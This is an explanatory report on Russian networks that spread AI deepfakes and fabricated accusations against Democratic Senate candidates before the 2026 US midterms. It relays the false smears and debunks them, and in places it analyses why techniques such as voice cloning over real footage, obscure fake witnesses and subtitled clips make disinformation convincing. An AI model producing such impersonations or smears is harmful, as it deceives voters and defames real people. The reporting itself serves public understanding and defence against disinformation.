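# The Russian deepfake campaign against Democrats in the 2026 US midterm elections

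## Background: the 2026 midterms and Russian influence operations

In the two months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two Russian networks, Matryoshka and Storm-1516, posted fake videos on X attacking the Democratic Party. In September, Matryoshka posted clips in which Hollywood actors appear to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. By late October, Storm-1516 was spreading fabricated accusations against Democratic Senate candidates. Both networks had also targeted American voters before the 2024 presidential election and French politicians during part of the summer of 2026.

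### What the midterms decided

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term and decide control of Congress. In 2026 Americans filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate. Before the election, President Donald Trump's Republicans held the House by 218 seats to 214 and the Senate by 53 to 47, counting two independents with the Democrats. If Democrats won either chamber, they could block Trump's legislation and open investigations. If they won the Senate, they could also reject his nominees for judgeships and the cabinet. Congress also funds foreign aid, including aid to Ukraine, so Moscow has a direct interest in who sits there.

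The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reported in *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) that mid-September polls showed Democrats with a strong chance of taking the House, while the Senate races were more competitive. If a few close state races decide control of the Senate, a small shift in votes could in principle change which party controls it.

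Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reported the early counts the next morning, and later counts raised the party's net gain to nine seats in the Senate and at least 45 in the House. Roy Cooper, whom one of the September clips attacked by name, won a Republican-held Senate seat in North Carolina. These results do not prove that the fakes did the party no harm, because the results without them are unknown.

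### Terms

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour in another country, often through accounts that hide who runs them. It does not require AI or even falsehood, since the best-known Russian material of 2016 consisted of real emails. A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning, one technique for making deepfakes, uses AI to produce new speech in a person's voice from recordings of that person. A forger can make a deepfake by laying cloned speech over real footage, without generating new pictures.

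Attribution means working out which people or state are behind a post or an account. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, explained the process for hacking cases in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). Analysts judge whether an incident stands alone, who probably carried it out, what the motive was, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Fake videos call for much the same steps. An analyst may be sure that an account belongs to a known network, usually because it behaves like earlier accounts, and still be guessing whether that network takes orders from Moscow.

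The view count under each post on X is the number of times X has shown the post. It can exceed the number of people who saw the post, because one user can see it several times and automated accounts can add views. Engagement means likes, replies, reposts and quotes. Amplification is reposting, quoting or artificial viewing that spreads a post further or makes it look more popular. An operation's own bots can raise these counts without any more voters seeing the post.

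### Influence and interference

US officials distinguish attempts to sway voters from attempts to tamper with the vote. *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a joint assessment by US spy agencies that the National Intelligence Council prepared, defines election influence as any open or covert effort by a foreign government, or by people acting for one, to affect an election, whether through its candidates, its parties or voters' preferences. Election interference is the subset of influence that targets the technical side of an election, including voter registration, the casting and counting of ballots, and the reporting of results. A fake video about ballot fraud therefore counts as influence but not interference, because it affects what people believe about the count without changing the count itself.

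Journalists often use "interference" for both influence campaigns and attacks on voting systems. The French government also calls campaigns like Matryoshka *ingérence numérique étrangère* ("foreign digital interference"), although Matryoshka did not involve tampering with voting machines.

The celebrity videos and false accusations are influence rather than interference in the strict American sense. Russia came closest to interference in 2016, when its intelligence services accessed systems at several state or local electoral boards, though the Department of Homeland Security judged that systems of that type played no part in tallying votes. CyberScoop's *Chinese, Russian interference attempts on 2022 midterms didn’t impact voting* reports that US agencies later concluded Russia had "almost certainly" accessed election-related infrastructure in two states and scouted election systems in every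 state. The agencies had seen no persistent foreign effort of that kind between then and the 2022 midterms. They suggested that foreign governments may expect other operations to achieve more, and that American systems had become harder to attack. In October 2026, after Congress received a new classified assessment, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters that nothing pointed to "the capability or the intent to do interference" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

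### Russian activity in US elections since 2016

Most of what the US government has made public about earlier Russian campaigns comes from declassified intelligence assessments. The public versions leave out the sources and much of the supporting detail, so readers can see the agencies' conclusions and confidence levels but cannot check them. In these assessments, "high confidence" means that a judgement is based on good and consistent reporting from several sources, though the National Intelligence Council warns that it can still be wrong.

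The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded with high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign in 2016 to damage Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, and to undermine faith in the election. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, took emails from the Democratic National Committee and party officials and released them through WikiLeaks and other outlets. State media and paid social media users, or "trolls", contributed openly. The agencies also judged that Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

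Russia changed its method in 2020. The National Intelligence Council concluded that Putin authorised operations against Joe Biden and the Democratic Party, and that the main effort was a story alleging corrupt dealings between the Biden family and Ukraine. People with ties to Russian intelligence fed the story to American officials and media. One of these people, the Ukrainian legislator Andriy Derkach, released audio recordings four times that year. Online, Russian operators sometimes tried to keep left-leaning Americans from voting by suggesting that neither candidate was worth supporting.

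The assessment of the 2022 midterms, which ODNI (2023) released a year after the vote, is heavily redacted and gives fewer examples. The agencies again found that Russia had worked to denigrate Democrats. Lillis reported in *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle in 2022* that the agencies knew of no foreign leader who had ordered an all-out campaign like that of 2016. They also saw no concerted Russian attempt to shape particular races, according to CyberScoop. The 2026 attacks on individual Senate candidates are therefore a departure from the last midterms.

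The declassified record for 2024 is a National Intelligence Council memorandum, *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), dated 8 October, before the vote. The Council expected Russia to keep denigrating American democracy and undermining confidence in the election after the polls closed. Most of the detail about Russia's 2024 campaign, including the first appearance of Matryoshka and Storm-1516 in a US election, comes from outside researchers and journalists.

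The agencies repeatedly cited Ukraine among Russia's motives. For the 2016 election, they pointed to Trump's friendlier positions on Russia, Syria and Ukraine, and to Putin's grudge against Clinton, whom he blamed for inciting mass protests against him in 2011 and 2012. In 2020, Russian officials attacked Biden for his leading part in the Obama administration's Ukraine policy, and the corruption story was also meant to reduce the Trump administration's support for Kyiv. By 2022, Russian operators were studying American demographics to find audiences they could turn against further aid to Ukraine, including supporters of "traditional family values". In the agencies' view, Russia's broader calculation is that a weakened United States would be less assertive abroad and more willing to bargain.

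Russia's hostility to Democrats follows from these aims, but its operations do not always favour Republicans. During the 2020 primaries, Russian accounts promoted outsiders in both parties and criticised Trump when his foreign policy conflicted with Moscow's. In October 2026, lawmakers who had read the new classified assessment told reporters that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

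US intelligence agencies did not assess whether the Russian influence campaigns of 2016 and 2020 changed the election results. Their job is to study foreign actors, and they do not analyse American public opinion.

### Matryoshka

The Matryoshka network is named after the Russian nesting doll. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group of analysts that has tracked bots since 2018, chose the name because the network's accounts hide behind one another and pass false stories along in layers. Some outlets translate the group's name as Bot Blocker. The research groups Check First and Reset documented the same activity as Operation Overload, and Microsoft calls the network Storm-1679.

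VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign manipulation online, described the network in June 2024 in *MATRIOCHKA* (2024). It traced the network's first known post, a fake Fox News report, to 5 September 2023. The network has regularly used other organizations' logos since then. Its operators made counterfeit news videos, apparently from stock footage and royalty-free music, as well as false screenshots, forged official documents and photographs doctored to show graffiti mocking Ukraine's president. A few accounts would post an item, and about half an hour later a few more would share it in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to check whether it was real. VIGINUM counted more than 500 targeted accounts in about 60 countries.

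It also judged that reaching a large audience was secondary to discrediting the fact-checkers and taking up their time. One fake piece of graffiti, sent to 162 accounts in April 2024, had 720 views eight days later. Other items reached more people. Corn (2026) recalls in *Putin Revives His War on American Elections* a 2024 video of a Times Square billboard that never existed, with an obscene message about the Democratic candidate Kamala Harris and gender surgery for children. The video passed 100,000 views on X within four hours.

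In August 2026, shortly before the American celebrity videos appeared, The Insider reported that the network was running fake stories about Gabriel Attal, a contender in France's 2027 presidential election.

### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is a separate network. The labels are similar because Microsoft gives groups it is still investigating provisional names made up of "Storm" and a number. The Storm-1516 label dates from April 2024, but French authorities trace the activity to August 2023. By July 2026, VIGINUM had tied the network to at least 205 operations in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Le Figaro*'s reporting.

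The network's videos usually show an actor, often with someone else's face swapped in by AI, who poses as a victim or witness and makes a false accusation against a politician. The video first appears on an obscure account or a fake news site, and influencers with large followings, some of them paid, then repeat it. In one 2024 video that Corn describes, an actor falsely claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run. A fake San Francisco news site carried the video, which drew millions of views. An operation with links to the network also spread a false abuse claim against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, which prominent right-wing commentators picked up. Corn, who has written a book on Russia's campaigns for Trump, concedes that no one can tell whether the claim affected the vote.

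The network moved on to the French presidential race in the summer of 2026. In July it circulated false claims about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister and declared candidate. By early August French authorities were also looking at fakes about Raphaël Glucksmann, a vocal critic of the Kremlin; The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) lists forged documents and AI-generated voices among the methods. *Ingérences russes* (2026), a report by the French radio station RTL on the attacks on Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal, says few people saw the French fakes directly, though the press covered them widely. Laborde (2026), in *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?*, counts the targets among the most pro-Ukrainian candidates.

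## The celebrity videos: what they said and how they came to light

Matryoshka turned to the American midterms in September 2026. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) lists its other targets in those weeks as Sweden's parliamentary election, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz, and a German-Ukrainian programme to produce 5,000 long-range drones. The European fakes imitated reports from outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. The American clips also used a news outlet's logo, but added celebrities.

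### The first sixteen clips

The Insider published a detailed first-hand account on 14 September, using information from Antibot4Navalny, and counted 16 videos. At least eight posts with two videos each appeared on X on 11 and 12 September, which would account for all 16 if none were repeated.

The actors shown include Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Alyson Hannigan, Eric Roberts, Jeri Ryan, Ed Begley Jr., Melora Hardin, and Christopher Lloyd and Lea Thompson of *Back to the Future*. In *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, a sceptical column for the conservative *FrontPage Magazine*, Greenfield (2026) called the choice of actors "on the obscure side" apart from Parker and Julia Roberts. The videos' makers used real footage of the actors and altered the sound.

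Every clip carries CNN's logo, which sits in the top left corner according to MS NOW (formerly MSNBC), an American cable channel whose report Greenfield quotes. The clips also carry two hashtags. One, #midterms2026, is a neutral label for posts about the election. The other, #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, is also the name of a supposed campaign that viewers are urged to join, so each clip looks like part of a movement that other stars have already joined.

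The Insider did not link to the posts because it wanted to avoid spreading them. It published the story in Russian and English, so the English phrases it quotes may not match the videos' audio word for word.

### The script and the accusations

In most of the 16 clips, the actor claims to have "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that the actor can no longer vote for the party. The accusations vary, but every video ends with a request to share it and not to support Democratic candidates in November.

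The actors appear to say they can no longer vote Democratic, which suggests that they used to. They therefore come across as disillusioned supporters, and Hollywood's reputation for backing Democrats makes this easier to believe. A Democratic viewer would have less reason to listen to an attack from a known Republican.

The most serious charge is that Democrats are "pedophiles" who use children "for their own purposes". The actors also appear to accuse the party of corruption, promoting hormone therapy, popularising the "rejection of family and faith", and supporting "the Zelensky regime". Lautman points out that most of these themes exploit disputes that already divide Americans. The phrase "the Zelensky regime" stands out because the Kremlin habitually calls the government in Kyiv a "regime", while a Hollywood actor is unlikely to use the word.

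The American clips reused a charge and a closing appeal that the network had used before. Earlier in September, the network's fakes had linked Swedish politicians to paedophiles and financial criminals. Its videos about the German drone programme had ended by urging people to pass them on to family and friends "by any means".

Some clips also name candidates. One cited by The Insider falsely claims that Roy Cooper, a candidate in North Carolina, said the country must let in another 12 to 15 million immigrants if Americans want cheap groceries. The precise figure makes the invented quotation sound like something Cooper said at a real event. It is also easier to disprove than a general claim that Democrats are criminals, since a voter can look for the speech and fail to find it.

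### The Jamie Lee Curtis clip

One fake video showed the actress Jamie Lee Curtis with subtitles criticizing Democratic policies on transgender rights. Its makers presented it as the work of *The New York Times*, so the criticism seemed to be published by the newspaper and backed by Curtis. *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026) describes the video in a summary of reporting by the *Times*.

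The subtitles matter because many people scroll through X with the sound off. They would see Curtis speaking and read her supposed words without hearing whether the voice sounded like hers. Torres does not say whether the makers also cloned her voice.

The message is much milder than the claim that Democrats are paedophiles. A viewer could imagine that a well-known actress disagreed with her party on one policy and that a newspaper reported it. X showed nearly 200,000 views for the video within a day, although bots can inflate that number.

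Curtis's publicist, Heidi Schaeffer, rejected the video: "There is not a shred of truth in that." Hers is the clearest response from anyone the makers impersonated. Neither The Insider nor Lautman quotes a comment from CNN or from any of the actors in the first 16 clips.

### Later clips

On 24 September the American fact-checking site Lead Stories published *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026), which debunked clips of three more actors. These clips carried the branding of *The New York Times* instead of CNN's, but the actors still appeared to endorse the "All Democrats Are Criminals" campaign.

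By mid-October the videos also impersonated Robert De Niro and Cher. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that names them alongside Julia Roberts. It is unclear whether they were in the first batch. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), from the independent Russian outlet Meduza, attributes the warning about De Niro and Cher to Antibot4Navalny and links to The Insider's article. That article's list includes neither of them, though it says the clips showed several other people.

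The Insider described a batch of sixteen clips, but the whole campaign was larger. This also explains why The Insider and Bloomberg differ slightly on the hashtags. The Insider reports them on the first clips, while Bloomberg, covering six weeks of material, says that only some of the celebrity videos urged people to join the hashtag campaign.

### Did any clip urge a Republican vote?

Press accounts differ on what the actors asked viewers to do. According to the subheading of MS NOW's report, they told voters to disavow the Democratic Party "and vote Republican". Greenfield objected that none of the videos seemed to promote voting for Republicans. In *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, Shalev (2026) reports that the cloned Parker tells Democrats not to vote in November at all.

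The Insider's account is the best guide because it describes how all 16 videos end, which is with a request to share the clip and withhold support from Democratic candidates. The passage Greenfield quotes from MS NOW's story is consistent with this, since it mentions appeals to share the clips and join the hashtag campaign but not to vote Republican. Greenfield was probably right on this point, and "vote Republican" looks like a headline writer's interpretation. Shalev's wording seems to turn "do not vote for Democrats" into "Democrats, do not vote".

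The script left viewers free to stay home or vote Republican. In a two-candidate race, a Democratic voter who stays home reduces the Democrat's margin by one vote, while one who switches to the Republican reduces it by two.

### The Cameo precedent

Three years earlier, pro-Russian propagandists had made American celebrities appear to say things they didn't mean, apparently without AI. They used Cameo, a website where anyone can pay a celebrity to record a personal message. The customer says who the message is for and its purpose, such as congratulations or advice.

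DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, published *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* in February 2024. The report examines a video attacking Maia Sandu, Moldova's pro-European president, that a TikTok account posted on 26 September 2023. In the video, seven celebrities, including Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and the rapper Xzibit, each greet Sandu warmly. Russian text then says that Hollywood stars support the Moldovan people's wish to overthrow her, and the celebrities repeat, in Russian, "let's bring down Sandu".

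The seven celebrities pronounce the Russian syllable by syllable. DFRLab concluded that they were probably reading it in Latin letters without understanding it. The footage did not appear to be a deepfake. All seven had active Cameo accounts with listed prices, and none had posted the video on their own social media. DFRLab inferred that someone had ordered the messages through Cameo and added the misleading text afterwards.

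Pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram then spread the video. Several Moldovan channels drew more than 85,000 views between them, and one pro-war Russian channel drew 192,000. DFRLab describes a similar case from July 2023, when propagandists paid Western celebrities for recordings, which they edited to portray Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as a drug addict. The propagandists added emojis and the logos of outlets such as the celebrity news site TMZ.

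The Sandu video resembles the 2026 clips. It carried the logo of a real broadcaster, the Moldovan channel TV8, although DFRLab found no sign that TV8 had shown it. It had a hashtag, #DavaiteSkinemSandu ("let's bring down Sandu"), and presented the stars as members of a spontaneous "flash mob". Eric Roberts appears in both campaigns. These similarities do not show that the same people made both, since DFRLab blames pro-Russian propagandists in general for the Sandu video and does not name Matryoshka.

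The Moldovan trick depended on the celebrities not knowing Russian, which much of the audience understood. It would be hard to repeat in a campaign aimed at Americans, because an actor asked to call Democrats criminals in English would understand the request and could refuse. Propagandists could still order a harmless message and add false captions, but any English speaker with the sound on would hear the actor's real words. Voice cloning removes these obstacles, along with the actor's fee and the wait for delivery. It also lets the makers add a candidate's name whenever they want.

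### How the clips came to light

Antibot4Navalny first flagged the videos. Brandy Zadrozny then reported on them for a national audience at MS NOW, and The Insider published its count and its account of the script on 14 September. By 16 September the European press was also covering the story. In Lithuania, a news site published 15min's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai tapo Rusijos dezinformacijos kampanijos taikiniu* (2026), with a title describing the midterms as a target of a Russian disinformation campaign.

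The network then targeted the reporter, Zadrozny. Shalev wrote on 17 September that fake clips were circulating in which she appeared to retract her story. This went further than the network's usual pestering of newsrooms, because a false retraction can make people who have heard of the story doubt it.

*The New York Times* reported a wider campaign on 18 September. According to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, the network had released apparently AI-generated videos in two waves over the previous week, on Bluesky as well as X. Some imitated CNN, the BBC or the *Times*. The videos made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates in nine states, on subjects including corruption, antisemitism, and gay and transgender rights.

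MS NOW credited Antibot4Navalny with the discovery, and The Insider relied on the group for its information, so the agreement between the two outlets is weak evidence that the details are right. The *Times* article drew on a second group of researchers at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, which also identified the operation as Matryoshka. Three days later, Graphika published its own findings in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*.

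### When the first clips appeared

Accounts of the starting date range from late August to 11 September. The Insider dates its eight posts to 11 and 12 September but does not say they were the first. Bloomberg says celebrity clips began appearing on X in early September. Lautman, writing on 16 September, says researchers had identified the 16 videos "over the past few weeks", which could reach back into August. But she dates none of the posts, and her count matches The Insider's, so she was probably describing the same batch loosely. Meduza says reports of the campaign surfaced in early September, but the article it links to is dated 14 September.

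Greenfield's column helps narrow the range. A user of Free Republic, a conservative forum, reposted it at 3 a.m. Pacific time on 12 September. By then MS NOW had learned of Antibot4Navalny's discovery, seen that the most popular posts had drawn only dozens of interactions, and published its report, and Greenfield had written a reply. The first clips must therefore have been online by 11 September, perhaps several days earlier. Bloomberg's "early September" fits this evidence best.

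### The warnings and what followed

Jean Le Roux of Graphika told the *Times* that the videos were the opening stage of a campaign focused on the US elections. "We definitely expect it to intensify," he said. Torres reported that Le Roux noted the American material had emerged just after elections in Germany and Sweden, which suggested that the network was moving from one country's election to the next. Lautman predicted that Russian operations would grow in October and continue through and after Election Day.

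The forecast for October was right. The three fake endorsements Lead Stories reported on came within a week of the *Times* article. By 16 October, Bloomberg had found scores of other clips alleging corruption and misconduct by Democratic candidates. A week later, NPR reported that Russian operatives were still producing AI-manipulated celebrity videos, alongside fake news reports and messages about Democrats turning away from Israel. The researchers NPR interviewed expected the next fakes to be about voting and ballot processing in the days around the election.

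Storm-1516 joined in on 20 October with two videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that by 28 October videos with suspected links to Russia were using the names and photographs of real people to smear two Democratic Senate candidates.

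## False accusations against individual Democratic candidates

Most of the celebrity clips attacked the Democratic Party as a whole, but both Russian networks also invented misconduct by individual Senate candidates. Matryoshka did this in September with clips styled as news reports. Storm-1516 did it in the last two weeks of October with doctored local newscasts and a man posing as a victim, and it took the names and pictures of private citizens to make the accusations convincing.

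### Matryoshka's fake news reports

Matryoshka's videos attacked nine Senate candidates between 10 and 14 September, according to Graphika: James Talarico (Texas), Jon Ossoff (Georgia), Chris Pappas (New Hampshire), Sherrod Brown (Ohio), Mary Peltola (Alaska), Roy Cooper (North Carolina), Abdul El-Sayed (Michigan), Joshua Turek (Iowa) and Troy Jackson (Maine). The X accounts that shared the videos were probably either fake or repurposed older accounts, and X has since suspended them.

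Democrats needed a net gain of four seats for a Senate majority. Several of these candidates were little known outside their own states, which suggests the operators chose them because of the seats they were contesting. Operators who only wanted to stir up anger at the party could have picked its national leaders.

Other clips from the same days copied the look of well-known news organizations. One with the BBC's logo falsely quotes the MS NOW reporter Brandy Zadrozny as saying that the Democratic Party is running a "false flag" campaign, in which it stages disinformation itself to blame Russia. Another, imitating Politico and dated 14 September, falsely quotes her as saying that "hysteria" about Russian interference is hurting the Democrats' approval rating. A clip with CNN's logo and Ed Begley Jr.'s name claims that Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Julia Roberts and other actors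 are filing a class-action lawsuit over the unauthorized use of their likenesses.

These three clips accuse the party rather than a candidate, but they also help the fakes about candidates, because a viewer who believes that Democrats invent Russian plots has a reason to dismiss the next warning about a Russian fake. The lawsuit story is the cleverest of the three because it is partly true. Somebody really had used the actors' likenesses without permission. Graphika groups the story with the clips that blame Democrats for disinformation, so the makers presumably wanted viewers to think the party was responsible.

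### James Talarico in Texas

Talarico, a Democratic state legislator, was running against the Republican Ken Paxton. He had taught English at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and Storm-1516 based its story on that job.

Shalev (2026) reports in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that in September someone opened an X account with the name and photograph of Zyon Lewis, a real former pupil of Talarico's, and then left it unused for a month. On 20 October the account posted two videos. Early voting in Texas had opened the day before, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), an unsigned article on an activist website. The man in the videos calls himself Lewis and falsely says that Talarico sexually assaulted him in 2012. The text of the post named the school where Talarico taught and his subject.

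Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) quotes the real Lewis, who said in a phone interview the next day, 21 October, "I've looked at it, and it's not me." He called the video "very bad AI". Asked whether Talarico had ever abused him, he said, "No, not at all. Not even close." Lewis was in Talarico's sixth-grade class in 2011 and 2012. He remembered Talarico as a great teacher who had never behaved oddly towards him or, as far as he saw, towards any other pupil.

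That interview is the best evidence against the accusation. The supposed victim says that nothing happened, so the case against the accusation doesn't depend on Talarico's word or on software that detects AI. Shalev adds that the San Antonio police have no report of an assault, but this is weaker evidence, since many victims never go to the police.

Talarico did teach Lewis at that school in that period, so a viewer who looked up Talarico's career would have found that it matched the story. Lewis told Lead Stories that he thought someone had taken "pictures and posts" from his Facebook account. The fake account's handle supports his guess, because it combines his name with the number in his Facebook page's address. It is less clear how the makers learned who had taught him, though they could have found this in an old post.

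According to Shalev, fifteen bots shared the accusation at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. The videos had hundreds of thousands of views within a day. Shalev writes a strongly partisan newsletter, so the details about the accounts deserve more caution than Lewis's recorded words, but they match how Storm-1516's videos usually spread. MPR News reported that X had removed the original post but that copies of this video and the later one about Brown were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

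The network reused a story from October 2024, when it had circulated a video of a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz, who had also been a teacher before entering politics. The new version required another Democrat who had once taught and a pupil to impersonate.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact gave the accusation its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". Ravitch (2026) shared the verdict on a personal blog in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, and brought the Russian fake into a domestic political argument by writing in the introduction that Republicans get desperate and spread lies when they start to lose. There is no published evidence of contact between Storm-1516 and any Republican body, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis,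 was vaguer about who was to blame, telling the Associated Press that "the most powerful people in the world" were slandering the candidate with deepfakes and foreign bots.

Talarico was also the subject of a fake that may have been unconnected to Russia. A week before the videos appeared, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) debunked an AI-generated picture supposedly from a security camera at his home. Anyone with an image generator could have made it, so it should not be attributed to Russia without further evidence.

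### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Brown, a former senator, was running against the Republican Jon Husted to return to the Senate. On 26 October, eight days before the election, a one-minute clip appeared on X that looked like a report from Cleveland 19 (WOIO), a local television station. Ohioans had been voting early since at least 9 October.

The clip begins with real footage, which Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report 'Four Former Staffers Have Accused Sherrod Brown'* (2026) traced to a broadcast of 21 October. The anchor, Nichole Vrsansky, says, "Also breaking now, we're learning more about the..." In the real programme, she goes on to discuss an attack ad against Amy Acton, a candidate for governor of Ohio. In the fake, an artificial voice continues the sentence with invented sexual assault allegations against Brown. The makers kept the station's clock and temperature display in the corner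 of the screen, so both videos show the same readings. This makes the fake look authentic but also helps fact-checkers match it to the original.

According to the false report, at least four former staff members accuse Brown of assaults between 2019 and 2024 in his Senate office, a hotel room and a Senate hearing room. The voice describes two of the supposed assaults without naming the women, and attributes another accusation to a real former legislative fellow, whom it names. The clip also shows pictures of Haya Akbik, who interned for Brown several years ago, and of other former staff members.

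Akbik told the Associated Press that any claims attributed to her were "completely made up". YAC News reports that the station and two former staff members named in the clip have called the claims false. Lead Stories searched the station's website and two news search engines and found no reports of such allegations.

At the end of the script, the voice says that all the women kept quiet about the assaults because they feared no one would believe them over a senator. Real victims often give this reason. In a fabricated story, it also explains away the lack of complaints, police reports and earlier press coverage, which a sceptical viewer might otherwise take as a sign of a hoax.

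An account styled as a global television channel posted the clip at 2:58 p.m. Ohio time. A second account, which presents itself as a news source, posted it at 10:35 that night with a summary of the allegations. Between the two posts, an anonymous research group called the Gnida Project blamed the clip on Storm-1516 in a post on X. (X gives later posts higher numbers, and the group's post has a lower number than the second account's.) NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published its own report the next day.

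### Troy Jackson in Maine, and other candidates

A video similar to the Brown clip targeted Troy Jackson, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Maine. The fake report, which had appeared by 29 October under the name of the local station WABI-TV 5, claimed that Jackson had threatened to cut members of his staff in half with an axe. The station's general manager, Kim Petry, said that the video "was not produced, aired, or authorized by WABI", according to Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026). As in Ohio, the makers dubbed a synthetic voice over a genuine local broadcast.

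An accusation of threatening people with an axe is easier to dismiss than one of sexual assault, but like the Brown story, it concerns how a candidate treats the people who work for him. The makers again relied on a station that viewers in the state already knew.

Talarico, Brown and Jackson had all been on Matryoshka's list of nine in September. This overlap is weak evidence that the two networks coordinated, because anyone trying to influence control of the Senate would study the same few close races. But voters in Texas, Ohio and Maine could have seen fakes about their candidate from both Russian networks.

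Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, reports that Senator Mark Warner named Ossoff and Talarico after a classified briefing in October as candidates "being dinged" by AI ads. In Ossoff's case, "ads" could mean Russian videos or advertising by his American opponents.

### Claims about the voting itself

The fakes about Talarico, Brown and Jackson concerned their personal conduct, not how officials run elections. In 2024, however, Storm-1516 staged videos of people destroying votes for Donald Trump, according to YAC News. Those videos are a recent precedent for the fakes about ballots that researchers told NPR in October 2026 to expect around election day.

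Russian operators had also spread stories that September of a rigged election in Germany. Before Berlin voted on 20 September, X accounts posted unverified claims that the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, Germany's two main governing parties, were manipulating the election. Graphika judged the accounts to be fake or repurposed. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation set up by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, published a supposed investigation claiming that Chancellor Friedrich Merz was trying to "cleanse the electoral field" of opposing parties.

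A hoax about destroyed or manipulated ballots can keep circulating during and after the count, and whichever party loses has a motive to believe it. The smear against Brown, by contrast, could hurt only Brown, and it lost most of its use once Ohio had voted.

### Famous faces and invented witnesses

Matryoshka's celebrity clips and Storm-1516's witness videos rely on different kinds of trust. Matryoshka hoped that viewers who already knew and liked Julia Roberts would extend that goodwill to a message she never gave. Few people watching the Talarico videos had heard of Zyon Lewis, so Storm-1516 had to rely on the details of the story and on viewers' sympathy for abuse victims.

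Lewis's obscurity also made it easier to produce a convincing fake. Millions of people know Roberts's voice and might notice a poor copy, but nobody outside Lewis's own circle could tell that the man on the screen looked or sounded wrong.

The accusation against Talarico is also more specific than the claims in the celebrity clips. An actor in those clips mostly announces a change of mind and supports it with a vague charge against the whole party, which a Democrat might dismiss as one film star's opinion. The false Lewis describes a crime by one man at a named school in a particular year. If true, the accusation would matter to voters of any party, and they would have only two weeks to check it. Talarico's denial could not settle the matter for a doubtful voter, because he would probably deny a true accusation too.

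Celebrity clips are easier to produce in bulk. The makers could give nearly the same script to one actor after another, as they did in the sixteen clips of mid-September. The Talarico videos required a suitable former pupil, an account opened weeks ahead and research into the candidate's career, and they were useful in only one state.

Using a real pupil made the story match the public record, but it also gave reporters someone to call, and Lewis refuted the story within a day. If the makers had invented a name, nobody could have come forward to deny it, although reporters might have established that Talarico never taught such a pupil. The Brown clip partly avoids this problem because two of the women in it are unnamed, so no individual can deny their stories. The named and pictured women make the rest more credible.

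The doctored newscasts combine features of both methods by using the authority of a familiar anchor and station, much as the celebrity clips use an actor's fame, to introduce witnesses the audience does not know. Local television suits this purpose because voters in Cleveland or Maine might expect it to be the first to report a scandal involving a state politician. But viewers can check a station's website more easily than they can track down a former pupil.

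### What happened to the people whose identities were used

Matryoshka's clips used actors' faces without permission and attributed opinions to them that could anger their fans. But as public figures, the actors had protections that Lewis and Akbik lacked. Jamie Lee Curtis has a publicist to issue a denial, newspapers print it, and anyone curious about her politics can find years of real interviews.

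Strangers heard a man using Lewis's name describe being sexually abused as a child. Within a day, a reporter called Lewis to ask whether it had happened. He had to address the claim publicly and quickly because the false story was spreading and Texans were already voting. He used part of the interview to defend his old teacher.

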